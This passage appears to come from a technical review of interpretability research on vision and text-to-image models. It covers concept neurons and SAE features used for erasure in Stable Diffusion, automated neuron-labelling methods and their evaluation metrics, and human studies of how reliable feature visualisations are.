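On a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 646 exposed body parts before the change and 25 after it. Feet, bellies and armpits made up 18 of those 25. Using ten features instead of one reduced the total only to 23, and using twenty reduced it to 17. The average CLIP score on captions of everyday scenes fell from 31.34 to 30.97, so most images still matched their prompts. This average could hide damage to closely related subjects, such as swimwear.

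The single feature is impressive, but the SAE's training data gave it an advantage. The 30,000 training prompts came from a collection of sexual or otherwise inappropriate prompts and from the same set used in the test. An SAE trained on ordinary captions might not have a separate feature for nudity. Stable Diffusion also seems able to produce nudity without this feature, since prompts designed to get around such defences still produced it 43% of the time, down from 99%.

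The result for violence was weaker. The share of violent images fell from 40% to 18%, while an older method that edits the model's weights reduced it to 14%. It also isn't clear that the feature represents violence. The words that defined the concept were "violence", "blood" and "bleeding", and one pair matched "a photo of a bleeding man" with "a photo of a man". A feature for blood would do well on such pairs but would do little to suppress violence without blood, such as a fist fight.

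### The same neuron at every step

In an MLP block of the denoiser that works on the full 64 × 64 grid, a single hidden unit has 4,096 activations per step, one for each position. Over 50 steps, that unit has 204,800 activations for one image, or twice as many if the runs for the empty prompt are included.

A neuron's effect can also change during denoising. At the start the grid is almost pure noise, so the denoiser can determine only broad features, such as where the horizon goes, and it adds details like brushstrokes and fur later. A neuron that helps to place a figure at step 5 might help to shade its coat at step 40.

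Averaging over the steps hides this. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 for the first five of 50 steps and 0 after that, while another has an activation of 1 throughout. Both average 1, but switching off the first neuron from step 6 onwards would change nothing.

Timing seems to matter for whole concepts too. *SDErasure* reports that generating each concept depends on a narrow range of steps, which it finds with a classifier built from the diffusion model. NeurErase acts only in the early steps. *PEAK* (2026) ranks SAE features by how strongly and how often they fire across the steps, then uses them to guide changes to the model's weights.

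Li and colleagues compared each matrix's responses with the concept as the prompt to its responses with no text, across all the denoising steps. For "church", the pattern of responses differed at steps 1, 25 and 50, and no single step was enough to identify the six matrices they selected.

The starting noise also affects the selection. Li and colleagues selected matrices for "parachute" using 60 random starts, then checked how closely selections from fewer starts matched that set. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.20 with one start, 0.45 with 20 and 0.83 with 50. A matrix combines many neurons, so single neurons may well be even less stable. Anyone who picks a concept neuron from a handful of images could easily pick the wrong one.

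There is still little direct evidence that a native neuron changes its role from layout to detail. A good test would be to switch off the same neuron during different groups of steps and compare the images.

### Turning a concept up

Removal experiments can't show that a neuron is enough to produce a concept, and few studies have tried strengthening one. Liu and colleagues considered only shrinking weights, because a weight can't shrink past zero but can grow without limit.

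*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) points to another difficulty. It treats a neuron as a list of weights and argues that the direction of this list encodes the concept. The activation of a key or value neuron is

$$w\cdot c=\|w\|\,\|c\|\cos\theta$$

where $w$ is the neuron's list of weights, $c$ is the token's vector and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Doubling $w$ makes the neuron respond twice as strongly to the same words, so it can't add anything that the prompt leaves out. Only turning $w$ changes which words the neuron responds to. To test whether a neuron can add a concept, a researcher has to set its activation directly.

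The clearest experiment in both directions used attention heads, which are much larger than neurons. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 concepts, including materials, weather and image styles. At every step as the model generated 2,100 images, they gave each head a point for the concept whose words it attended to most.

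They then weakened the heads one after another by multiplying their attention to the prompt's words by −2. A copper object stopped looking like copper after they weakened the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it looked like copper until they had weakened 71.

Park and colleagues also tested strengthening heads, using words with several meanings. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong one, such as flowers when "lavender" means the colour. When they increased the attention of the heads for the intended concept and reduced it for the unwanted one, the share of prompts drawn with the wrong meaning fell from 63% to 16%. This is close to the addition test, except that the prompts already implied the right concept, so the heads didn't have to introduce it.

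### Abstract concepts and newer generators

Most of the evidence is about objects, particular subjects, nudity and artists' styles. Styles are the closest of these to abstract concepts because they have no fixed subject, but Van Gogh's is still easy to recognise from its brushstrokes. There seems to be almost no evidence about native neurons for emotions, regions or seasons in Stable Diffusion.

Researchers have applied other methods to such concepts. *GrOCE* (2025) shows images after removing "smile" and "violence", but it uses a graph of related concepts and doesn't look for neurons. Park and colleagues' result for weather comes from attention heads, not neurons. The z-score ranking could be used to look for a grief neuron by comparing prompts with and without "grieving". The hard part would be judging whether the image shows grief, since a CLIP score could be as high for a rainy window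 as for a sad face.

The evidence for concept neurons in newer generators is even thinner. When Li and colleagues applied ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer, the targets were missing from 98% of images. But the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 25.4 to 15.2, so the pruning seems to have damaged the generator as a whole. CeFlune achieved 97% removal with a CLIP score of 24.8, and 93% removal on FLUX. However, CeFlune fine-tunes a few matrices, so its results show that this approach can work in a transformer but don't establish that the transformer has concept neurons.

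Part of the difficulty could come from the text encoder. Basu and colleagues also studied DeepFloyd, a diffusion model that uses T5 instead of CLIP. The layers that controlled a fact depended on the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the president of the United States. Editing those layers produced nonsensical images. In CLIP's text encoder, each token takes in information only from the words before it, so the last token of "Van Gogh" holds much of the relevant information. T5's tokens also take in information from the words after them. *CGCE* (2025) found that even after a method had removed the flagged words from a T5 prompt, harmless words such as "woman" still carried the flagged words' meaning. A ranking based on only one token would miss what the other tokens carry.

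In Stable Diffusion 3, the text tokens pass through the denoiser alongside the image, so their vectors change from step to step. The text keys and values, which stayed fixed in the older models, therefore change too, and a search for concept neurons would have to track both the text tokens and the image through the denoising steps.

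## Naming neurons automatically and scoring the names

Goh and colleagues named CLIP's neurons by hand, which is too slow for a network like ViT-B/32, with its 36,864 MLP neurons. Researchers have therefore written programs that give each neuron a label, a word or phrase proposed as its meaning. Most start from the images that activate the neuron, but a few, such as the second-order lens, start from its effect on the output.

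An early program, Network Dissection (2017), uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked which pixels belong to a dog, a wheel, something red and so on. The program compares the area where a neuron fires with the area marked for each label. It accepts a label if the overlap is more than 4% of the two areas combined. Marking the pixels takes a lot of work, and the program can't give a neuron a label that nobody has marked.

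### Matching a neuron to a word

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead of the marked pixels. It needs a set of ordinary images, called probe images, and a list of candidate words. It can name neurons in any vision network.

1. Use CLIP to score how well every probe image matches every word.
2. Run the network on the same images and record the neuron's activation for each one, averaged over the grid if the neuron is a channel.
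3. Choose the word whose scores best match the activations.

Here is an invented example with three images and two words:

| Probe image | CLIP score for "winter" | CLIP score for "holiday" | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy village | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Christmas tree in a living room | 0.24 | 0.28 | 3 |
| Beach with palm trees | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0 |

Cosine similarity is the simplest way to compare the columns. The neuron's similarity is 0.93 with "winter" and 0.71 with "holiday", so its label is "winter".

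With thousands of probe images, this works badly. Suppose we add 1,000 photographs that don't activate the neuron at all, and CLIP gives each of them 0.20 for "winter" and 0.14 for "holiday". The similarities drop to 0.059 and 0.068, and "holiday" wins because of images that have nothing to do with the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng think cosine similarity did poorly in their tests for roughly this reason. The measure they settled on, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most:

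$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_x\log\big(1+p_x\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\big)-\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word $t$ for image $x$, out of the whole list of words. $p_x$ is the assumed probability that image $x$ shows what the neuron detects. It falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is 0 for the rest, so their terms are log 1, or 0. The last term, $p(t)$, measures how well the word fits the top images of neurons in the same layer on average, which lowers the score of vague words that suit almost every neuron.

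Oikarinen and Weng tested both measures on the output neurons of a ResNet50, where the right label for each neuron is the name of its class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, cosine similarity found the right label for 15.9% of the neurons and SoftWPMI for 95.0%. Their method labelled five layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

Hidden neurons have no official labels to check against, so two evaluators judged whether the generated labels for 500 of them matched each neuron's top ten images, giving half a point for a partial match. The average score was 65.5%, but the evaluators agreed on only 68.4% of the neurons.

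### Limits set by the words and the probe images

CLIP-Dissect can only label a neuron with a word from its list. For the same output neurons, Oikarinen and Weng used a language model to measure how close in meaning each label was to the true class name, with 1 for identical names. The average similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Researchers usually don't know which words describe a hidden neuron, so their results are likely to be closer to the first two scores. A single word also can't describe a neuron like the one in CLIP that fires for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

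The probe images matter as much. SoftWPMI's result fell from 95.0% with ImageNet photographs to 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures of 100 kinds of thing. Surprisingly, the method still correctly labelled 46 of the 118 neurons for dog breeds, although CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs. Presumably some pictures of other things look enough like a given breed to raise both the neuron's activation and CLIP's score. If the probe set has no drawings or printed words, the results can't show whether a multimodal neuron responds to them.

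Some labels are wrong because they name something that often appears with what the neuron detects. In the early layers of another ResNet, CLIP-Dissect labeled a neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that seems to detect blue "underwater". It also failed to describe a neuron that fires for white backgrounds, since CLIP's scores depend mostly on the main subject of a picture.

### Using CLIP to name CLIP's own neurons

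The comparison is partly circular when the neuron also belongs to CLIP. The neuron helps determine CLIP's image vector, which determines the scores in step 1, so some agreement between the activations and the scores is built in.

This can hide CLIP's mistakes. Suppose a CLIP neuron fires for photographs of dogs with "pizza" written across them. CLIP matches those photographs with the word "pizza", so the program labels the neuron "pizza" and gives the label a high score. Someone reading the label would expect the photographs to show food.

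It can also make a neuron seem to encode more prejudice than it does. CLIP's vectors for the printed words "terrorist" and "Muslims" are unusually similar. If CLIP makes the same association with photographs, a neuron that fires only for mosques could get a label related to terrorism, even though the association comes from other parts of the network.

As Oikarinen and Weng point out, their method works with any model that compares images with text, so a newer model such as Google's SigLIP could replace CLIP. That probably helps with quirks specific to CLIP, but it may not help much with associations common on the internet, because SigLIP also learned from images and their captions. People who sort images without seeing the activations, as Cammarata did for three neurons, avoid the circularity but are far slower.

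### Labels from language models

A language model can write a label in its own words instead of choosing one from a list. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) took the 100 images that most activated a CLIP neuron and kept the 36 that were most alike. They arranged these in a grid and asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, what the images had in common.

They then checked the label against sibling concepts, which are other members of the same category. If a neuron detects golden retrievers, it should fire more for them than for corgis. Random photographs are a poor test of this, because most contain neither breed and "corgi" would do about as well as "golden retriever". The check works like this:

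1. A language model names a broader category for the label and lists five siblings.
2. It writes pairs of captions, one with the labelled concept and one with a sibling.
3. A diffusion model draws 50 images of the concept and 50 of its siblings.
4. The score is the share of the 2,500 possible pairs in which the image of the concept activates the neuron more than the image of a sibling.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 was labeled "nfl team merchandise". Its siblings included tennis team merchandise, and it scored 0.984, or 2,460 of the 2,500 pairs. This is good evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to sports merchandise in general. But the score depends on which siblings the language model generates. If they all come from other sports, a neuron that responds to anything about American football would score just as well.

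Hoang and colleagues compared their labels for 512 neurons in this layer with those of MILAN, an older program trained on people's descriptions of neurons. MILAN labeled 168 of them "text", while the new method often gave the particular word that a neuron responds to or the subject of the text. However, the new method uses another CLIP model to select the 36 most similar images, so some of the circularity remains. This step also tends to remove all but one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings before the images are given to GPT-4V.

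### Agents that run their own experiments

MAIA goes further and lets the language model design experiments. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave GPT-4V tools that it calls by writing short programs. It can look up a neuron's 15 top images, generate new ones with Stable Diffusion, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activation on all of them. For a neuron that seems to detect bow ties, for example, it can compare the activation on an image of a pet wearing a bow tie with the activation on an image of a child wearing one. It can also have a second copy of GPT-4V, which isn't shown the hypothesis, describe the results.

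Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons, built from an object detector so that the correct labels were known. Some fired for either of two things, and others only for a combination, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of labels with the true answer. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to labels from human experts who had used the same tools 53% of the time. MAIA still needed supervision because it sometimes drew conclusions from very few images or looked mainly for evidence that supported its first guess. The image generator also didn't always follow instructions, such as a request for a flagpole without a flag.

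A successor called SAIA, introduced in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), tests its own conclusions by generating new images with and without the feature it has settled on. If the model's scores for the two groups are too close, the agent starts another round of experiments. In one case, it had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings, but it revised this explanation after the new images showed that bears with a child playing with them scored highest. It usually stopped after two to four rounds. SAIA also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them. This finding is about CLIP's output, but the agent needs only one number per image, so the same procedure should work for a neuron.

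*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tests features more directly. It strengthens one SAE feature inside a vision-language model while the model processes an empty image, then prompts the model to describe the image. The description reflects how the feature affects the output, much like a label from the second-order lens. Labels based on both this experiment and the top images were better than labels based on the images alone.

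Labelling neurons with agents is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) reports that running the agent MAIA with GPT-4o cost $65 for 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 in a vision transformer. At those rates, labelling the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 would cost about $1,700 to $3,000. *AnyBottle* (2026) narrows thousands of SAE features to a handful and uses an agent only on those.

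### Testing a label with generated images

If a label is right, pictures of what it names should activate the neuron. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this into a general test. A diffusion model draws images from the label, and the network runs on these and on a control set of ordinary photographs. CoSy then reports two metrics. With $A_1$ for the activations on the generated images and $A_0$ for those on the control images, they are

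$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A_0||A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf 1[a<b]\qquad\text{MAD}=\frac{\text{mean}(A_1)-\text{mean}(A_0)}{\text{sd}(A_0)}$$

AUC is the share of pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image activates the neuron more, so a useless label gets about 0.5. MAD is the difference between the two sets' average activations, measured in standard deviations of the control set. Suppose four control images give activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and two generated images give 1.5 and 3. The generated image has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The averages are 2.25 for the generated images and 1 for the control images, and the control set's standard deviation is 0.71, so the MAD is about 1.8.

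Kopf and colleagues first tried CoSy on output neurons from four networks. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared labels for 50 hidden neurons in each of several networks. These are some of the AUC scores:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
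| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses the label with the highest AUC on labelled photographs. MILAN does little better than chance. Some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard for the generator to draw, which may partly explain its low score. A correct label for an abstract concept, such as "nostalgia", could also score low for this reason. Kopf and colleagues reply that a label should be easy to understand anyway. They also found that labels for neurons in lower layers got lower scores, whichever program had produced them.

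SAND, a naming method from 2025 that takes account of where in an image a neuron fires, came with a stricter test. It counts the share of generated images that land in the neuron's top 0.1% of activations. For ordinary images this share is 0.001 by definition. These are the averages for two layers of a ResNet-50:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAND | 0.239 | 0.381 |
| Network Dissection | 0.177 | 0.119 |
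| CLIP-Dissect | 0.154 | 0.228 |
| MILAN | 0.143 | 0.082 |

In layer 1, SAND's labels did best, but only about 24% of the images made from them reached the top 0.1%. SAND's lead over Network Dissection there could be due to chance, because the standard errors are 0.040 and 0.028. Its lead in layer 4 is more convincing. Network Dissection does relatively well in layer 1, probably because Broden includes colours and textures, which early neurons tend to detect.

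### Precision and recall of a label

Suppose a neuron fires strongly for 500 images in a large collection, and a program labels the neuron "dog". Of the 500 images, 460 show dogs, so the label's precision is 92%. But the collection has 10,000 dog images, and the neuron fires strongly for only 460 of them, so recall is 4.6%.

Anyone who checked the label against the top images would accept it, although the neuron fires strongly for fewer than 5% of the dogs. Perhaps it responds to something narrower, such as dogs in snow. The 65.5% for CLIP-Dissect came from this kind of check, so it doesn't measure recall. SAND's test measures how often pictures of the labelled thing activate the neuron, but not what else activates it.

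*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposed two sanity checks for such metrics. Both start from a correct label and a list of the images that fit it. The first removes a random half of the list, as if the label were too specific. The second doubles the list by adding random images, as if the label were too general. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

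In the dog example, precision and recall each fail one check. After the first change, 5,000 images count as dogs, including about 230 of the 500 that activate the neuron. Precision halves to 46%, but recall is still 4.6%. After the second change, 20,000 images count as dogs. Recall halves to about 2.3%, but precision stays at about 92%, because hardly any of the added images activate the neuron.

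Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on 18 metrics, using neurons from vision and language models as well as idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of the neurons every time. The table gives some of the results for real neurons. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The table keeps the meanings from the dog example.)

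| Metric | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Difference between average activations | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation over all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation over top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

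Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. IoU (Jaccard similarity) here measures the overlap between the images that fit the label and those that activate the neuron. F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low, and AUPRC summarises the trade-off between them at different thresholds. For the dog neuron, IoU is 460/10,040, or 4.6%, and F1 is 8.8%, so the label scores poorly on both.

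Cosine similarity passed these checks, despite working badly in CLIP-Dissect, because they used yes-or-no labels. An image without the concept counts as 0, whereas CLIP gives even irrelevant images a positive score. Oikarinen and colleagues still have reservations about cosine similarity, because adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can change its value a lot.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a dog, wrongly labeling another one in 1,000 as showing a dog barely changes a metric that averages over all the images without dogs.

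Tests with generated images also count every image made from the label as a positive example and every control image as a negative one, even if some control images show what the label describes. The metrics that are robust to these errors, including both of CoSy's, also favour labels that are too specific. If a neuron fires for all pets, the label "dog" can score as well as "pet", because every generated dog activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall with generated images and precision with real ones, then combining the two into F1.

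### Comparing the programs over all images

Correlation passes the checks, but it requires someone to say for every image whether the label fits. In their study of crowd-sourced evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $600 per label, or $108,000 for the comparison they had in mind. They reduced the total to $720 by showing people only the most informative images and correcting for mistakes, since their raters were wrong about 13% of the time. They compared one-concept labels from five programs for 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. The second column shows the results when SigLIP's own guesses about the images don't influence the correction:

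| Program | Average correlation | Without SigLIP's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 | 0.165 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 | 0.137 |
| MAIA | 0.125 | 0.108 |
| INVERT | 0.122 | 0.101 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations came first in both columns. It uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so the second column is the fairer comparison. However, SigLIP also helped select the images that people saw. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations won because it is designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, while the other programs focus on the strongest ones.

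All these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.195 means the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Mistakes by the raters explain part of this, but a one-concept label evidently leaves out most of what these neurons do.

The two programs that use language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than much simpler ones. Their labels were often too specific because they described only the top images, and the labels varied more in quality from neuron to neuron. Yet *Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai et al., 2024) reported that people chose its labels as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest rival. They compared the labels with the top images, a test that rewards only precision. The later study also ran Describe-and-Dissect with a different language model, though probably not a worse one.

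The ranking might be different for CLIP, since neither network in the comparison is a CLIP model. It might also be different for SAE features, whose top images tend to describe them better. But *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) scores SAE features of vision models using five top images and five random ones, the kind of sample that made correlation fail the sanity checks.

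## How far the pictures can be trusted

People and programs usually name a neuron after looking at pictures that activate it, so a misleading picture can produce a wrong label. An optimised picture can mislead even if it is clear and activates the neuron strongly. It may activate the neuron through patterns that ordinary photographs don't contain. It may not help anyone predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. It also shows what activates the neuron most strongly, which may be a poor guide to the neuron's usual behaviour. Researchers have tested all three problems, though mostly on networks other than CLIP.

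### Guessing which photograph activates a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people can predict which images activate a neuron more. The experiment used channels from Inception V1, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each channel, participants saw nine pictures that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. These pictures were either feature visualisations, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then saw two new photographs, one that activates the channel strongly and one that activates it weakly, and picked the one they thought would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

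In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs from the dataset. Without any examples, they were close to chance. When they were right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The feature visualisations helped, but less than the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

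A second experiment with 23 participants varied the number of pictures:

| Examples shown | Feature visualisations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating picture | 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating pictures | 72% | 91% |

The bottom row repeats the set-up that gave 82% for feature visualisations in the first experiment. The result was different this time, and few people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. Photographs worked better than feature visualisations in both experiments. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than the others.

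The two images to choose between were also photographs, which might seem to make the comparison unfair. Borowski and colleagues argue that photographs are the right test because researchers mostly want to know how a network treats natural images.

### Covering part of the photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation can show whether a channel responds to a dog's face or to the grass around it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether this helps people in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies. They covered a square in one copy where this reduced the activation most, and a square in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who has learned from a feature visualisation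 that the face matters should choose the copy with the grass covered.

Fifty people took the test with each kind of example:

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

Feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Without examples, people still beat chance, at 60%, presumably because they could guess that the main object matters more than a patch of sky. Even the blurred photographs, which point directly to the important patch, didn't help more. This suggests that the task is hard whatever pictures people see, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest advantage for optimisation.

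### Larger networks, including CLIP

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether newer networks have neurons that are easier to understand. They ran the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. Two were CLIP models (a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B) trained on 400 million examples. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

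With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to predict, and no network did better than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). Feature visualisations were less helpful than photographs for every network that had them. The team didn't make any for the transformers because there was no generally accepted method for doing so.

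In both CLIP models, unlike in most of the other networks, units in later layers were considerably easier to predict than units in early ones. Goh and colleagues found their multimodal neurons in the last convolutional layer, so an average over all layers may make those neurons look harder to understand than they are. The test also didn't cover responses to drawings or printed names.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows that these scores are partly inflated. It repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have scored at chance, but they scored 60.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32. They could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out an answer. If those examples all show corn, for instance,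 the photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit responds to.

The vision transformer ranks above the ResNet-50 when each is compared with its own baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is 26 to 27 points above its own. Colin and colleagues didn't run this control on the CLIP models, so it's unclear how much of CLIP's 80% comes from elimination.

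They then designed two tests that participants couldn't answer by ruling out options. Participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where a feature fires in them. They then either clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. After quality checks, 377 people remained. In the clicking test, a score of 50 is chance. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions were.

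| Network | Clicking | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they did worst on it in both tests, so feeling sure of a picture's meaning is weak evidence of having understood it. The results are for features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), not neurons. Every participant saw the optimised picture and the photographs together, so the effect of each can't be separated.

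### Whether both kinds of image take the same path

A picture could help people guess correctly and still activate the neuron in an unusual way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proposed a check for this. If an optimised picture of a cat activates the "cat" output for the same reasons as a photograph of a cat, it should also activate similar units in the layers before it. The test works as follows:

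1. Make a feature visualisation for each output class of Inception V1.
2. Run the network on the visualisations and on ordinary photographs, and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, measure the correlation between two photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$, and between two photographs of different classes, $s_{\text{diff}}$.
4. Measure the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, $s_{\text{vis}}$.
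5. Average over the classes and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.40 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.22 between the optimised cat and a cat photograph. The score is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.1, so in that layer the optimised cat is hardly closer to real cats than an aeroplane is.

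The scores were roughly zero in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised picture may have different edges and textures from a photograph. But the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain a cat's parts. They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

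That conclusion seems a little too strong. Photographs of cats also share sofas, carpets and typical lighting, which raise $s_{\text{same}}$, and a good visualisation ought to leave these out. This should produce some gap, but it is unlikely to explain scores near zero over most of the network. The test covered one network and one visualisation method, and it used output classes because the right photographs for them are known. For a hidden neuron in CLIP, a researcher would have to use dataset examples instead, which may be unrepresentative.

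The same article also shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show arbitrary images while its accuracy barely changes.

### What the most activating image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can learn from extreme images alone. They treat a neuron as a function $f$ from images to activations. A perfect visualisation gives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values. They ask how well someone could use these to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

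There is always a trivial answer, which is to guess the midpoint every time. This is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any method, there is another network with the same two extreme images and values on which the method's largest error is at least this big. No method is even guaranteed to tell correctly whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

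A simple case shows why. Imagine two neurons that respond to the amount of smile, $s$, and the amount of heart symbol, $h$, in an image, each between 0 and 1:

$$f_1=9s+h\qquad f_2=s+9h$$

The two neurons have identical visualisations, because for both the most activating image has a full smile and a full heart, with an activation of 10, and the least activating image has neither, with an activation of 0. But an image with a smile and no heart gives 9 for one neuron and 1 for the other, so any single prediction made from the visualisations is wrong by at least 4 for one of them. With weights closer to 10 and 0, that error approaches 5, which is no better than guessing the midpoint.

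The negative result also holds for convex functions and for neurons whose activation only rises as an input rises. A full guarantee is possible only in trivial cases, such as a straight line with one input, which two points determine. If the activation is known to change slowly enough from image to image, one can at least tell whether a given image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

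These proofs concern guarantees, so pictures can still be useful for real neurons. Borowski's participants did much better than chance with them. The proofs also assume that the viewer has only the two extreme images. In the example, one extra photograph of a smile without a heart would distinguish the two neurons.

### Why the strongest responses are a poor sample

The images that activate a neuron most strongly are a very small sample, because such high activations are rare. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, only about one image in 740 produces an activation more than three standard deviations above the average, and only about one in 3.5 million produces one more than five above it.

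Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people understand a unit's responses to images that don't activate it most strongly. For the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, they kept the same examples but made the two photographs in the question less extreme. The next level down used images at the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit more than 99% of images do. People's accuracy fell almost to chance when the examples were feature visualisations. It was higher when the examples were photographs, but still much lower than before. The strongest activations didn't form a separate group, so there was no obvious sign that the less extreme images activated the units in a different way.

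Images that activate a neuron moderately can also reveal things that the top ones don't. CLIP's Africa neuron, for example, fires most for flags and names but moderately for people's appearance. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a network whose known bias showed up in the middle of the activation range but not in the strongest examples. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in language models, suppressing only one range of a neuron's activation removes a concept with less damage to other concepts than suppressing the whole neuron. This suggests that one neuron can carry different information at different activation strengths.

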